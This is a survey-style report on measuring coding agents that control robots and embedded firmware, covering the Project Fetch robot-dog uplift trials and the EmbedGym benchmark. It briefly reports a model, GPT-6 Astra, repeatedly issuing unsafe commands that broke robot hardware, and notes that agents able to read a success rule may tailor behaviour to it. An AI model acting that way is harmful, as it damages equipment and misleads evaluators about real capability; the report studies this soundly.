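# Measuring AI systems' ability to act on the physical world through code

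## How code reaches the physical world, and what there is to measure

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps. Engineers built such agents to repair software, but the same agents now write and repair programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) surveys this field. These programs cause physical changes, such as turning a wheel, opening a valve or releasing a drop from a pipette. Measuring how well an agent does this is harder than measuring its ordinary programming, because several layers of equipment lie between the program and the physical change, and each can fail in its own ways.

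### The chain from program to actuator

An AI model can control a small wheeled robot with a distance sensor on its front by writing a program, which the model's harness then runs. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code and returns the results; OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. When the program reaches a line such as "drive at 1 metre per second", it calls a device library, a collection of functions that translate such requests into messages the device accepts. The message travels over a cable or radio link to a controller, a small computer on the robot that compares the wheels' actual speed with the requested speed many times a second and adjusts the current to the motors. Motors, grippers, valves and pumps are all actuators, devices that turn commands into physical change. The resulting motion depends on the floor, the battery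 and the load. The distance sensor measures the result, the library turns its signal into a number, and the program uses that number to compute the next command.

Robot arms add a geometric step between the command and the movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a simulated two-armed robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. For each hand, the model specifies a position in metres, an orientation, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. An inverse kinematics routine calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there. The robot then moves towards those angles in 25 steps a second, each moving the hand at most 2 cm, which limits the hand's speed to half a metre per second.

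*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of robot and separated two easily confused messages, the acceptance of a request and the report of its result. The software checks each request and, if the target is out of reach, returns an error without moving the arm. Otherwise, it tells the model that the request was accepted and gives the planned duration of the motion. The model can see where the hand ended up only from the next set of camera images and measurements, which includes the distance between the requested and actual positions. An agent can therefore have every request accepted even if the hand stops short of the cup each time.

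### A robot, a wall and half a metre

Suppose the wheeled robot starts 3 m from a wall, drives towards it at 1 m/s and must stop 0.5 m away. If the wheels brake at 2 m/s², the robot rolls v²/(2a) = 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m after braking begins. If 0.1 s passes between the measurement and the start of braking, the robot travels another 0.1 m. The program therefore has to order the stop when the wall is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.85 m away. A few lines of code can do this by repeatedly reading the distance, comparing it with 0.85 m and setting the speed to 1 m/s or 0.

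Each fault in the table below leaves a program that compiles and runs without an error message.

| Layer | Fault | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Program | It opens the port of the rear sensor, which faces an open room, so the reading never falls to 0.85 | In the wall, at full speed |
| Device library | It returns centimetres and the program treats them as metres; the value starts at 300 and reaches 0.85 when the wall is 0.85 cm away | In the wall, at nearly full speed |
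| Sensor | It delivers a new reading only every 0.5 s, and the program works with a stale one in between, up to 0.5 m out of date | Anywhere from 0.5 m away to touching the wall |
| Controller | It acts on the stop command 0.4 s late, which at 1 m/s costs 0.4 m | 0.1 m from the wall |
| Actuator and floor | On a polished floor the wheels brake at 1 m/s², so the robot rolls 0.5 m | 0.25 m from the wall |

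A programmer who tests this code in the usual way, with a mock sensor in place of the real one, will find none of these faults, because the mock sensor is on the right port, reports in metres and responds at once. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a study of 247 papers on robot testing, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the documentation of ROS, the Robot Operating System through which most research robots expose their sensors and motion commands, recommends such substitutes because they make results repeatable. Larger robots are also prone to stale readings, because their components run at the same time but at different rates, and each uses the last data it received from the others. In the restaurant robot that the study uses as its example, one component publishes laser scans, another estimates the robot's position from them, and others plan a path around the tables.

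### Three control approaches

A control approach is the way an agent drives a robot. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large set of simulated robot tasks, lets agents choose among three control approaches.

In direct control, the model chooses each action itself. For example, it receives a distance reading, sends a speed, and waits for the next reading. The time the model takes to answer delays each action. World Action Agent, a system in the survey by Li and colleagues, averages 31 model calls and 150 seconds per attempt, or about five seconds a call. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 5 m in that time. Direct control therefore suits scenes that stay still, or simulators that pause while the model works.

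In code to control, the agent writes a program that chooses the actions. For example, a loop that stops a robot at a wall can read the sensor many times a second without calling the model again. The program also remains after the attempt, so an engineer can run it from another starting point, compare it with an earlier version or find the line that failed, whereas a session of direct control leaves only a transcript of the agent's choices.

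The remaining approach is to train a policy. The agent sets up the training of a neural network, for instance by writing a reward function that gives points for stopping at 0.5 m and deducts them for touching the wall. The network trains in a simulator and then sets the wheel speeds itself. A mistake in the reward function may only be found after the training run, so this kind of work is the slowest to check.

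Such training produces a learned policy, a neural network that maps sensor readings to robot actions without an intermediate program. A policy that also takes a written instruction is called a vision-language-action model. Robotics laboratories train many of these from human demonstrations, without a coding agent. Studies of coding agents use them for comparison, as does this report.

### From Code as Policies to coding agents

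The practice of having a language model write a robot's program took shape in 2022. Earlier systems had let a model pick skills one at a time from a fixed list. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few written commands paired with Python code, gave it a new command and ran the Python it produced. The programs called primitives, which are ready-made functions such as "find the cup" or "move the hand to this point". When told to move right until it saw an apple, the model wrote a two-line loop that set a sideways speed until the object detector reported an apple. The paper gave less evidence for tests closer to real hardware. On 37 programming problems with unit tests, the best set-up passed 95%. On a simulated table of blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task, success rates ranged from 62% to about 98% across groups of tasks. For the real arm and the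 real kitchen robot, there were demonstrations but no success rates. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a program can do only what its perception and movement functions allow, and that they could not tell in advance whether a given program would be correct.

Over the next few years, researchers built special-purpose loops in which models wrote robot programs, reward functions or whole simulated scenes, while software engineers separately developed agents that could edit, run and debug a repository. Li and colleagues say these two lines of work met in 2026, when general-purpose coding agents began working inside robot environments. Such an agent can look at camera images from just before and after a failed grasp, change the target from the centre of a pot to its handle, and run the program again from dozens of starting positions. Most of this work is in simulation, though some teams have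 extended it to physical robots. Some teams give the agent rich primitives, while others give it little more than a terminal and the robot's raw interface. CaP-Bench, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, deliberately varies how much the agent is given.

### Why software tests do not carry over unchanged

An agent that repairs ordinary software usually finds a test suite in the repository and can run it with little effort after every edit, but a robot comes with nothing comparable. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models that work with images as well as text, attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and a robot's motion, which is continuous and partly random, and depends on the machine's shape, its calibration and what it touches.

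Somebody has to define the success criterion. "Stop 0.5 m from the wall" doesn't specify how many centimetres of error are tolerable, whether to measure from the sensor or the bumper, or whether a robot that bumps the wall and rolls back has passed. The judge is whatever decides these questions, and it may be a rule on the simulator's state, an instrument, a person or another model. In one of the simulated tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the robot must pick up a named object and the judge requires a lift of at least 10 cm, so a robot that raises the right object 8 cm fails. Simple checks on the code are a poor substitute for judging the outcome. ViLaIn, a system that Li and colleagues discuss, turns instructions into formal planning problems. Before any robot moved, at least 99% of these problems were well formed, but in the hardest domain only 58% led to a valid plan.

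Outcomes also vary between runs of the same program. Chur and colleagues point to sensor noise, differences in how actuators respond, and outside disturbances. One good run shows only that a program worked once. Even ten runs leave wide uncertainty, since eight successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Repeating a simulation with the same starting conditions and random numbers reproduces the old result, so it doesn't count as a new trial.

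More trials mean more resets, which return the scene to an earlier state so that an attempt can be repeated. Version control can restore a program in a second, but in trials with a physical robot, a person or a purpose-built routine has to restore the scene, and robot time costs money. Li and colleagues observe that a routine that restores only convenient states lets trials continue but leaves out the states where the program most needs testing. Even without a physical robot, testing code can cost far more than writing it. A full run of Eurekaverse, a system that writes practice terrains for a four-legged robot, takes about 15 dollars in language-model fees and then about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

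Because of these costs, most testing is done in simulators. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classed as mainly about the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 the real world. But simulated friction, materials and sensor noise differ from the real ones, so a program behaves differently in simulation than on the physical machine. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and practitioners knew about it well before coding agents arrived. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), a survey of 82 robotics developers, lists it among the main obstacles, along with poor reproducibility and the expense of running simulators. Hardware-in-the-loop testing avoids part of the problem. It runs the program on the real device, measures the device's behaviour and feeds the measurements back, which would expose the wrong port and the confused units on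 the first attempt.

Physical commands can damage equipment, which also distorts the measurement. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which broke hardware, though nobody was hurt. They treat the remaining trials as a selective sample that cannot establish the model's reliability. Ordinary software isolation does not prevent such damage, because a process with no access to the rest of the computer can still swing a robot arm into a table.

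Finally, the agent gets information about the world only through sensors. A programmer can print any variable in a program, but a real robot has no function that returns the exact position of a peg. A simulator can supply that position. Information that a real robot's sensors would not provide is called privileged information, and success that relies on it is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform on a physical robot. Tasks can still be hard with privileged information. In another study that Li and colleagues review, an unmodified coding agent received the true position of every object and still failed to insert a peg precisely.

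### What every measure has to fix

A score for an agent in the physical world means little without five facts: the task, the interface, the information available to the agent, the time allowed and how the result is judged. Zhang and colleagues stated all five when they had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot directly. The model attempted 42 exercises from the RoboDojo benchmark, 50 times each. It had one command to move the arms and grippers and another to give up, but no built-in command for grasping or placing. It received three camera views, the robot's joint angles and a text on how the benchmark scores the task, but no depth measurements or object positions. It could make up to 100 calls per attempt, and the number of robot steps was limited separately. The benchmark's rules determined the result, and the model could not declare success. Its success rate, the share of attempts that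 finish the task, was 22.48%. Its progress score, an average that gives credit for partial completion, was 28.97 out of 100.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. JustRUA, a later study in the survey by Li and colleagues, started from the same harness and model and ran 111 attempts across the same 42 exercises. This time the model kept the full history of each attempt, received depth estimates, moved in shorter stretches, could compute positions in code and had no limit on the number of decisions. With these changes, the score rose from 29.7 to 50.3. Because the time allowed matters even by itself, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* sets two limits for every task, the standard number of robot steps and ten times that number.

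Readers also need to know whether the agent could consult the judge. An agent that can read the success rule may adapt its behaviour to it, so the same success rate supports a stronger claim when the rule is hidden. When people take part, they are part of the task. An uplift study, which compares people working with an AI system to people working without it, therefore has to specify who the participants are and what they already know about robots.

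## Timed trials with people and a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an uplift study on robot programming. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. A random draw put four on a team that could use Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's best model, and four on a team that had only the internet. The robot was a Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped that Berman, Ilie and colleagues later used for other tests in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). Less than a year after the first trial, Anthropic repeated most of the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 programming the robot by itself. Together, the two trials compare people, people with AI, and AI alone on the same kind of robot.

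Anthropic admits that robotic fetch has little practical value. It wanted a task that would fill a working day without leaving both teams stuck at the start, which would have hidden any difference between them. Earlier in-house tests, in which Claude trained a controller for a simulated quadruped, also suggested that the model still needed human help with this kind of work.

### Eight tasks in one day

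The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller to get used to the hardware. They then connected their own computers to the robot and read data from its video camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Next, they had to steer the robot to the ball and back using their own driving program. In the last phase, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

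| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Finished | Finished |
| Receive video from the robot | Finished, after a hint | Finished |
| Receive lidar data | Finished near the end of the day | Finished |
| Write a program for driving the robot | Finished, faster | Finished |
| Fetch the ball by steering with that program | Finished | Finished |
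| Track the robot's position | Finished, faster | Finished |
| Detect the ball | Not finished | Finished |
| Fetch the ball autonomously | Not finished | Not finished |

The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude needed about half the time. The team without Claude had help from the organisers. An incorrect claim online had led it to discard the easiest way of connecting to the robot, and it still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Five of its six finished tasks required that connection, so without the hint it might have finished only one.

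Claude did not speed up every task. After connecting to the robot dog, the team without Claude wrote its driving program sooner, although its operators had to steer by occasional still images while the other team's program streamed live video. The teams were closer on position tracking. The team with Claude took about as long as the other team to reach a nearly correct solution, in which the coordinates were flipped. It then tried a different approach, which failed, and returned to fix the flipped coordinates. Its members tended to work in parallel, each with their own copy of Claude, and some of what they built distracted from the task, such as a controller that took natural-language commands like "do push-ups".

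This team made two common robot-programming mistakes. Its detector for green balls worked in testing but failed at first when the ball lay on green artificial grass. Earlier in the day, the team had ordered its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, a distance of 5 m, when the other team's table was less than 5 m away. A command of this form ends only when the time is up, whatever is in front of the robot. An organiser caught the dog and switched it off before it hit anything. The count of finished tasks does not reflect the incident.

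### Why the connection mattered most

Claude made a larger difference to connecting to the robot than to any other sub-task. There are several ways to connect to the Go2, and the online information about them varies in accuracy. All eight participants could write software, but they still had to try different methods to find one that worked on their particular robot. A failed attempt looks much the same whether the method is wrong or only the settings are. The team with Claude went through the methods faster and avoided the false leads.

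The sub-task also has a clear outcome, because camera images either arrive on the laptop or they don't, and everything later in the day depends on it. The problem recurs with every new device, so Anthropic treats progress on it as an indicator of how well AI models will handle unfamiliar hardware. Before the August trial, Anthropic staff tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the whole exercise alone, and it got stuck at the same point as the team without Claude.

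The Go2 was unfamiliar to the participants, but a language model may have seen manuals and other people's code for it during training. *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging* (Englhardt et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave the correct bus addresses of the BME280, a sensor for temperature, pressure and humidity, but could not give the address of the MAX9611, an amplifier less often discussed online. Connecting quickly to a Go2 is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would do with a machine that few people have written about.

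### Opus 4.7 on its own

*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) used the same series of tasks as the first phase, except for two. One required holding a physical controller, which Claude could not do. In the other, a researcher would have fetched the ball with the program Claude wrote. The researchers confirmed that the program worked but did not time this task. They ran three trials of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, at maximum reasoning effort, on the remaining six tasks. It finished five of the six tasks.

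| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks all three finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for those four plus ball detection | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Access to Opus 4.1 halved the team's time on the four shared tasks, from 361 minutes to 181. Opus 4.7 alone was 37.7 times as fast as the team without Claude and 18.9 times as fast as the team with it. With ball detection included, the team with Claude took 264 minutes and Opus 4.7 took 12.1, so the model was about 22 times as fast. By subtraction, detection alone took the team 83 minutes and Opus 4.7 about two and a half, even though the model started from an outdated detection algorithm and had to work around it.

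The team with Opus 4.1 wrote about nine times as much code as the team without it, and about ten times as much as Opus 4.7 did alone. Opus 4.7 needed slightly less code than the unaided people, and much of it worked on the first run. The large amount of code written in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how hard the tasks were, because four people exploring in parallel will write a lot of code when each has an assistant that can produce it with little effort.

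A researcher still had four jobs in the second phase: plugging the laptop into the robot, entering the initial prompt, approving commands, and approving the move to the next task. None of these involved writing code. But by plugging in the cable, the researcher may have settled part of the question of which kind of connection to use, which had taken the team without Claude all morning. Approving the move to the next task also let the model know that the previous one was complete, which the researchers judged by observation.

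### Why the ball did not come back

Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to return it there. The team with Claude had also fallen short at this stage in 2025. People using a handheld controller could return the ball after some practice. When they saw it drift off course, they related the drift to their last push and adjusted the next one.

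Direct control is too slow for such corrections. According to Berman and colleagues, controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while current models without extended reasoning give 0.2 to 0.4 answers a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. Nudging a ball tolerates slower control than balancing on four legs, which the Go2's own walking software handles, but an answer every 2.5 to 5 seconds is still too slow for a rolling ball.

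The task was therefore to write a program that makes the corrections. Whoever writes it must work out in advance how far a given push sends this ball on this floor, and what the robot should do when the ball veers off. That takes reliable perception and repeated attempts, each with a reset. When Berman and colleagues had models walk a real Go2 to a marked table about 25 feet away, older models sometimes missed the table and described the robot as approaching it when the robot was moving away.

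An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers overcame this obstacle and wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software, but they did not test this in their three trials.

### How much the ratios can bear

The August experiment randomly assigned eight people to two teams and timed each team, so it has only one result per condition. If one participant had already known how to connect to a Go2, chance would have decided which team got that advantage, and the result might have been quite different. One team per condition is too few to estimate how much two teams with identical tools would have differed. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was small, the experiment lasted a single day, and the tasks were practically trivial.

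Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff are unusual because they use Claude every day. That experience helped the team with Claude and put the other team at a disadvantage. Members of the team without Claude remarked on how strange it felt, and some thought their coding had become less sharp. Part of the measured uplift may therefore come from taking a familiar tool away. The company expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI.

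The ratios of 19 and 38 in the second phase have further limitations. The human times include reading documentation, discussing what to do and learning how an unfamiliar robot behaves. They are a fair measure of how soon a group of novices could get a robot working, but not of how fast an engineer with a year's experience of the Go2 would be, since neither phase timed one. The total of 361 minutes may also count some time twice, because one member of the team without Claude kept working on the lidar while the others moved on. However, the human times are for teams of four, so comparing hours of labour would favour the model even more.

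Both ratios cover only tasks that everyone finished. They exclude autonomous fetching, the overall goal, because nobody achieved it, so the average describes the part of the work that suits the model. There were also only three trials. Three successes in three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 29%, although the similar times across trials suggest more reliable performance.

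Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose the task, supplied the participants, judged the outcomes and published the results. It reported the failures too, which counts in its favour, but no outsider has repeated the trial. The task description had also been public since November 2025, seven months before the second report. If Opus 4.7 had help from its training data, public code and manuals for the Go2 seem a likelier source than Anthropic's post, whose account of the connection problem contains no code. Nothing published shows that either was in the training data. A trial on a robot released after the model was trained would show whether it can do the task without such help.

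The objections weaken the ratios far more than the change in outcome, which doesn't depend on how anyone counts human minutes. Opus 4.1 could not complete the connection step on its own, while Opus 4.7 completed it and finished four more tasks in about twelve minutes.

### Other trials with and without AI

Controlled comparisons of people programming hardware with and without AI are rare, and their results vary more than one would expect from Project Fetch. In an early study, published by Englhardt and colleagues in 2023, fifteen people with a background in electrical engineering or computer science wired up and programmed small circuit boards. They did some tasks without AI, some with GPT-4 in a chat window, and some with GPT-4 plus written guidelines for using it. In one task, they had 40 minutes to connect a BME280 sensor to an Arduino board and send its readings by radio to a second board.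 All five people with GPT-4 and the guidelines scored 100%, while those without GPT-4 averaged 25%.

Much of that gap may come from the guidelines, which Englhardt and colleagues credit with a good part of the success. Scores were generally low on a task with a heart-rate sensor, averaging 37%. GPT-4 often misread the request and wrote code that transmitted a heart rate instead of the raw pulse signal. The experiment provides only about as much evidence as a pilot study, which is what the version of the paper published in 2024 calls it.

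A timed trial can also miss a loss of quality. In *Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers* (Baldini, Braccini and Roli, 2025), thirteen students programmed a simulated wheeled robot to find and follow a black line, seven with Microsoft's Copilot and six without it. The Copilot group generally finished sooner, although some students lost time repairing its code. The researchers then ran each program 100 times on each of five tracks, two of which the students had never seen. The unaided group did better on average on every track, and when the researchers multiplied the sensor noise by five, its programs held up while the Copilot group's deteriorated. Thirteen students are too few to establish a general rule, but extra noise is part of the sim-to-real gap, and timing alone would have shown only Copilot's advantage. Similarly, nobody tested whether the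 finished programs from Project Fetch would work in another room.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 60 people programmed a simulated mobile robot arm using behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching diagram that the robot works through repeatedly, checking conditions and choosing actions. In one task, the robot had to put a green cube in a bowl and stack three others, but the green cube started on top of one of those three. Participants had 15 minutes per task and used one of several versions of the editor, ranging from purely manual to one with a full assistant that combined GPT-4 with a planning algorithm and two search methods. People with the full assistant outperformed both people without it and the assistant running alone.

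The second finding depends partly on the choice of tasks. Styrud and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that the planner and the language model did not solve immediately, which left something for a person to contribute. GPT-4 was also already an old model when the study appeared.

The trial closest to ordinary industrial work found almost no gain from using an AI agent. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four professional programmers at AKE Technologies, a German firm that automates production lines with ABB robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, each programmer worked half the day with an agent and half without. The halves were swapped on the second day, so everyone did each type of task once with the agent and once without. The six types of task, each meant to take 30 to 60 minutes, included finding eight planted errors, reversing a path and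 stacking batteries. The head of the team set the tasks and graded the results by the firm's standards.

The agent did not make the programmers faster or better, except on a task that required many nearly identical movement routines. They gave the agent even trivial changes to make and ignored the special commands the researchers had prepared. They also missed the visual feedback from the simulator they normally use to check a robot's movements. By the second day, the results with the agent had improved, particularly in following the firm's programming rules. The programmers had gained practice by then, but the researchers had also rebuilt the set-up to give the agent the robot's reference manual from the start, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

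Several differences could explain why Fares and Herbold found so much less uplift than Anthropic did. Customer data could not leave AKE's premises, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model small enough for the firm's single H100 graphics processor. The programmers already knew their robots and their programming language, so the agent could not save them a morning of failed connections. They were also newer to agents than Anthropic's staff, and in Fares and Herbold's study, experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots. Uplift seems to be largest when people lack knowledge that the model has.

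### Helping first, working alone later

Ilie and colleagues see a sequence in their results that they also observed in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models do most of the work alone. In the 2023 study, which illustrates the first stage, participants wired the parts and in effect served as GPT-4's sensors, describing what happened in the chat window. One participant with no hardware experience reported the Arduino's faulty output in detail, and GPT-4 traced it to a text-formatting function that cannot handle decimal numbers on that board. In the 2026 trial, Opus 4.7 read the camera and lidar data directly, and the researcher handled only the cable, the prompt and the approvals.

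Project Fetch provides two points on this path, each from a different model. It had no group of people working with Opus 4.7, so it cannot show whether a person would still add anything. The unfinished ball task is an obvious place to test this. At AKE, the helping stage had barely begun for professionals in 2026.

A model may also succeed at a task alone long before it does so routinely. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* measured this gap with a drone that had to find a person in an office and follow them. This time the outside partner, Andon Labs, built the benchmark in consultation with Anthropic and ran it without giving Anthropic access. It split the job into five sub-tasks that it could repeat in simulation, and compared the models with algorithms its own staff had written with coding agents, reasoning that few people now program without them. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15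 models from three developers, matched those algorithms at least once in ten runs on four of the sub-tasks, but its average performance matched them on only three. Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. The remaining weakness was building a map of the office from video. On the real drone, Fable 5 followed its target more closely than the staff's algorithm did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

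## Tests on microcontrollers and electronic devices

A trial like Project Fetch takes a day and gives one result per team, but researchers can test thousands of programs for small electronic devices because the parts are cheap and software can simulate most of them. These devices run on microcontrollers, chips that combine a processor, a little memory and the circuits for the connecting pins. The programs on these chips, called firmware, control thermostats, keyboards and the motor controllers inside robots.

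An agent writes firmware on an ordinary computer, compiles it for the chip's processor and flashes it (copies it into the chip's memory). The firmware controls the hardware by writing to registers, which are memory locations whose bits switch functions on and off. A wrong bit can leave a sensor in the wrong mode without an error message.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements that firmware must meet before an engineer can trust it. The firmware must boot and run without crashing, communicate correctly with its sensors, circuits and networks, respond properly to changes in input, such as a button press, and meet its timing requirements, sometimes to within less than a millisecond. Successful compilation is only a first step toward meeting the first requirement. Engineers check the rest at a bench, with a board, a wired circuit and a few instruments. EmbedGym provides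 a software version of this bench for agents that work through a text terminal.

### A workbench in software

EmbedGym emulates four microcontrollers instruction by instruction, so the agent can compile its program as usual and run the same binary that it would flash onto a real board. When the program requests a temperature, EmbedGym passes the request to a model of the thermometer chip, which checks its simulated registers and returns the bytes that the real chip would send. EmbedGym has 41 such models, which cover sensors, displays and other parts. A circuit solver recalculates the voltages whenever a pin, knob or button changes, which exposes faults such as reading a released button as pressed. For wireless tasks, EmbedGym adds simulated devices and services, including a phone, a web server and a database.

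The agent operates this bench with three typed commands. "Set" changes a continuous quantity such as light, "do" triggers an event such as a button press, and "read" returns the state of a pin, a display or the program's text output. Each command specifies a time on the emulated processor's clock, and EmbedGym pauses the processor at that time to carry it out. The clock starts when the agent's code starts, because chips take different amounts of time to reach that code after power-on. The ATmega chips take about 4 microseconds, whereas the ESP32-S3 takes 400 to 500 milliseconds. If the clock started at power-on, a button press at 100 milliseconds would reach an ATmega program while it was running but an ESP32-S3 program before it had begun.

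In one task, the firmware must switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient mode every second and print both readings. The agent's first version wrote the wrong control bit when switching to ultraviolet, so the sensor stayed in ambient mode. When the agent could only compile the program, it saw no errors and submitted the faulty version. When it could also run it, it saw the same readings every time, 0 for ultraviolet and 45,000 for ambient light. It accepted these values because a working sensor would also read 0 in a room without an ultraviolet source.

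The working and faulty programs gave different results only when ultraviolet light was present. Once the agent could change the inputs, it set the ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the ambient level to 49,380. Two seconds later, the program printed the new ambient value but still gave 0 for ultraviolet. The agent corrected the bit, repeated the test and got 1,500.

### What active testing adds

Zhao and colleagues built 598 tasks for this bench from 117 specifications, most of which they repeated on six combinations of chip and software kit. The agent receives a description of the required behaviour and a table showing which pin connects to which part. A test then runs a fixed script against the finished program. The script might set a thermometer to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and check at 2 and 2.5 seconds that the display shows 31, the alarm light is on and the text output reads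 31 °C. The program passes only if it satisfies every check. The agent cannot see the script or the reference solution.

Eight models attempted every task with three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 runs. In the compile-only condition, the agent received only build errors. With passive logs, it could also run its program and read the text output. With active testing, it could use all three commands.

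In the compile-only condition, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when run, which left a pass rate of 79.9%. Passive logs raised the pass rate by only 0.9 points, because they turned 7.1% of the tasks from failures into passes but another 6.1% from passes into failures. Zhao and colleagues attribute the new failures to the unchanging output of idle sensors, which misled agents into altering programs that had worked. Some of these reversals may also be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once per condition. Active testing brought the pass rate to 89.1%, with gains of 4.9 to 14.7 points for individual models.

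The benefit of more feedback depended on how the device received its input. For the tasks that a model failed in the compile-only condition, the table gives the share that the same model passed with more feedback.

| Input to the device | Passed with passive logs | Passed with active testing |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage from a knob or analogue sensor | 29% | 83% |
| Button press or typed command | 34% | 63% |
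| Reading from a sensor on a digital bus | 43% | 64% |
| Message from a phone or server | 21% | 27% |

If nobody turns a knob, its voltage stays constant, so a threshold that works backwards cannot be detected from passive logs. Active testing may have added so little for network connections because they already produce diagnostic messages during setup.

Extra steps did not make up for missing feedback. In the 30 steps after the first successful build, the pass rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with compiler messages alone and by 18.2 with active testing. But feedback could make up for a weaker model. GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of tasks with active testing at a cost of about a quarter of a cent per task, while Grok 4.6 passed 89.5% without active testing at 7.5 cents per task.

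Agents with access to a test bench can still test poorly. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that failed despite active testing, and in almost all of them the agent had run its program with changed inputs. In 43% of the failures, the agent overlooked a fault visible in its own output. In another 35%, it tried only normal inputs and never reached the case that failed. Most of the rest ran out of steps or money.

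The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks, so the benchmark has little room left to measure better ones. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the benchmark's component models, task descriptions and tests, while other AI models reviewed them and tried the tasks. It may follow its own instructions more easily than instructions written by others, but the study did not measure this advantage.

### Checks that accept broken programs

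Earlier evaluations used weaker checks. IoTPilot, a system for writing device software, counted a program as correct if it compiled and its text contained the expected function names. AutoEmbed ran programs on physical boards but relied on printed messages that a language model had written into the code. A program that prints "alarm on" but then switches the alarm pin the wrong way produces the same message as a correct program.

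Zhao and colleagues compared both criteria with their hidden hardware tests. Of the programs that passed the compile check, 29% to 39% failed on hardware behaviour, depending on the chip. Of those that passed the self-printed check, 25% to 38% failed. Zhao and colleagues define these figures as the share of accepted firmware that is broken, but sometimes describe them instead as the share of broken firmware that the checks accept.

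The hidden tests run on an emulator, so they are reliable only if it behaves like real hardware. To check this, the researchers took 30 tasks, chose one passing and one failing program for each, and ran all 60 on physical boards. The board's behavior matched the emulator's in 59 cases (98.3%). The exception was a program for an electronic compass that read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to the sensor's datasheet, the readings stay frozen until a program has read all three, so the program failed in the emulator. The physical compass was a clone without this restriction, so the faulty program appeared to work.

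All 30 passing programs worked on the boards. This is good evidence, but at the 95% confidence level, up to 12% of such programs could still fail on real hardware. The comparison also covers only parts that EmbedGym already models, so it doesn't measure how well the emulator would predict the behaviour of a new chip with an incomplete datasheet.

Before EmbedGym, *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had already used simulated hardware instead of printed messages to judge programs. It tested models from 2025 and earlier on 126 problems with simple parts such as buttons, lights and small displays, and a browser-based simulator checked the state of each part. Because of network delays, every state had to last at least two seconds, so the benchmark could not test fast timing. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 55.6% of the problems on an Arduino board when it had the circuit diagram.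 When models had to move a working Arduino program to ESP-IDF, the manufacturer's software kit for ESP32 chips, the best result was 29.4%.

Many of those errors were elementary. In one program, the digits 0 and 9 had the same code for a seven-segment display. Other programs counted a single button press several times, because a button's metal contacts bounce before they settle. About 42% of the ESP32 programs that Xu and colleagues examined contained syntax errors. Syntax errors now cause few failures in EmbedGym, although its agents could also read the compiler's messages and try again. Most of the remaining failures there are programs that build but don't behave as intended.

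### Physical boards and instruments

Before EmbedGym, some of the same researchers had tested firmware entirely on physical boards. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced IoT-SkillsBench, which has 42 tasks on each of three boards, with 23 kinds of attached parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write each program in one pass, without compiling it or seeing it run. The researchers then compiled each program and flashed it to the board, and a person checked what the device did. The researchers repeated every condition five times, and the checking took about 100 hours.

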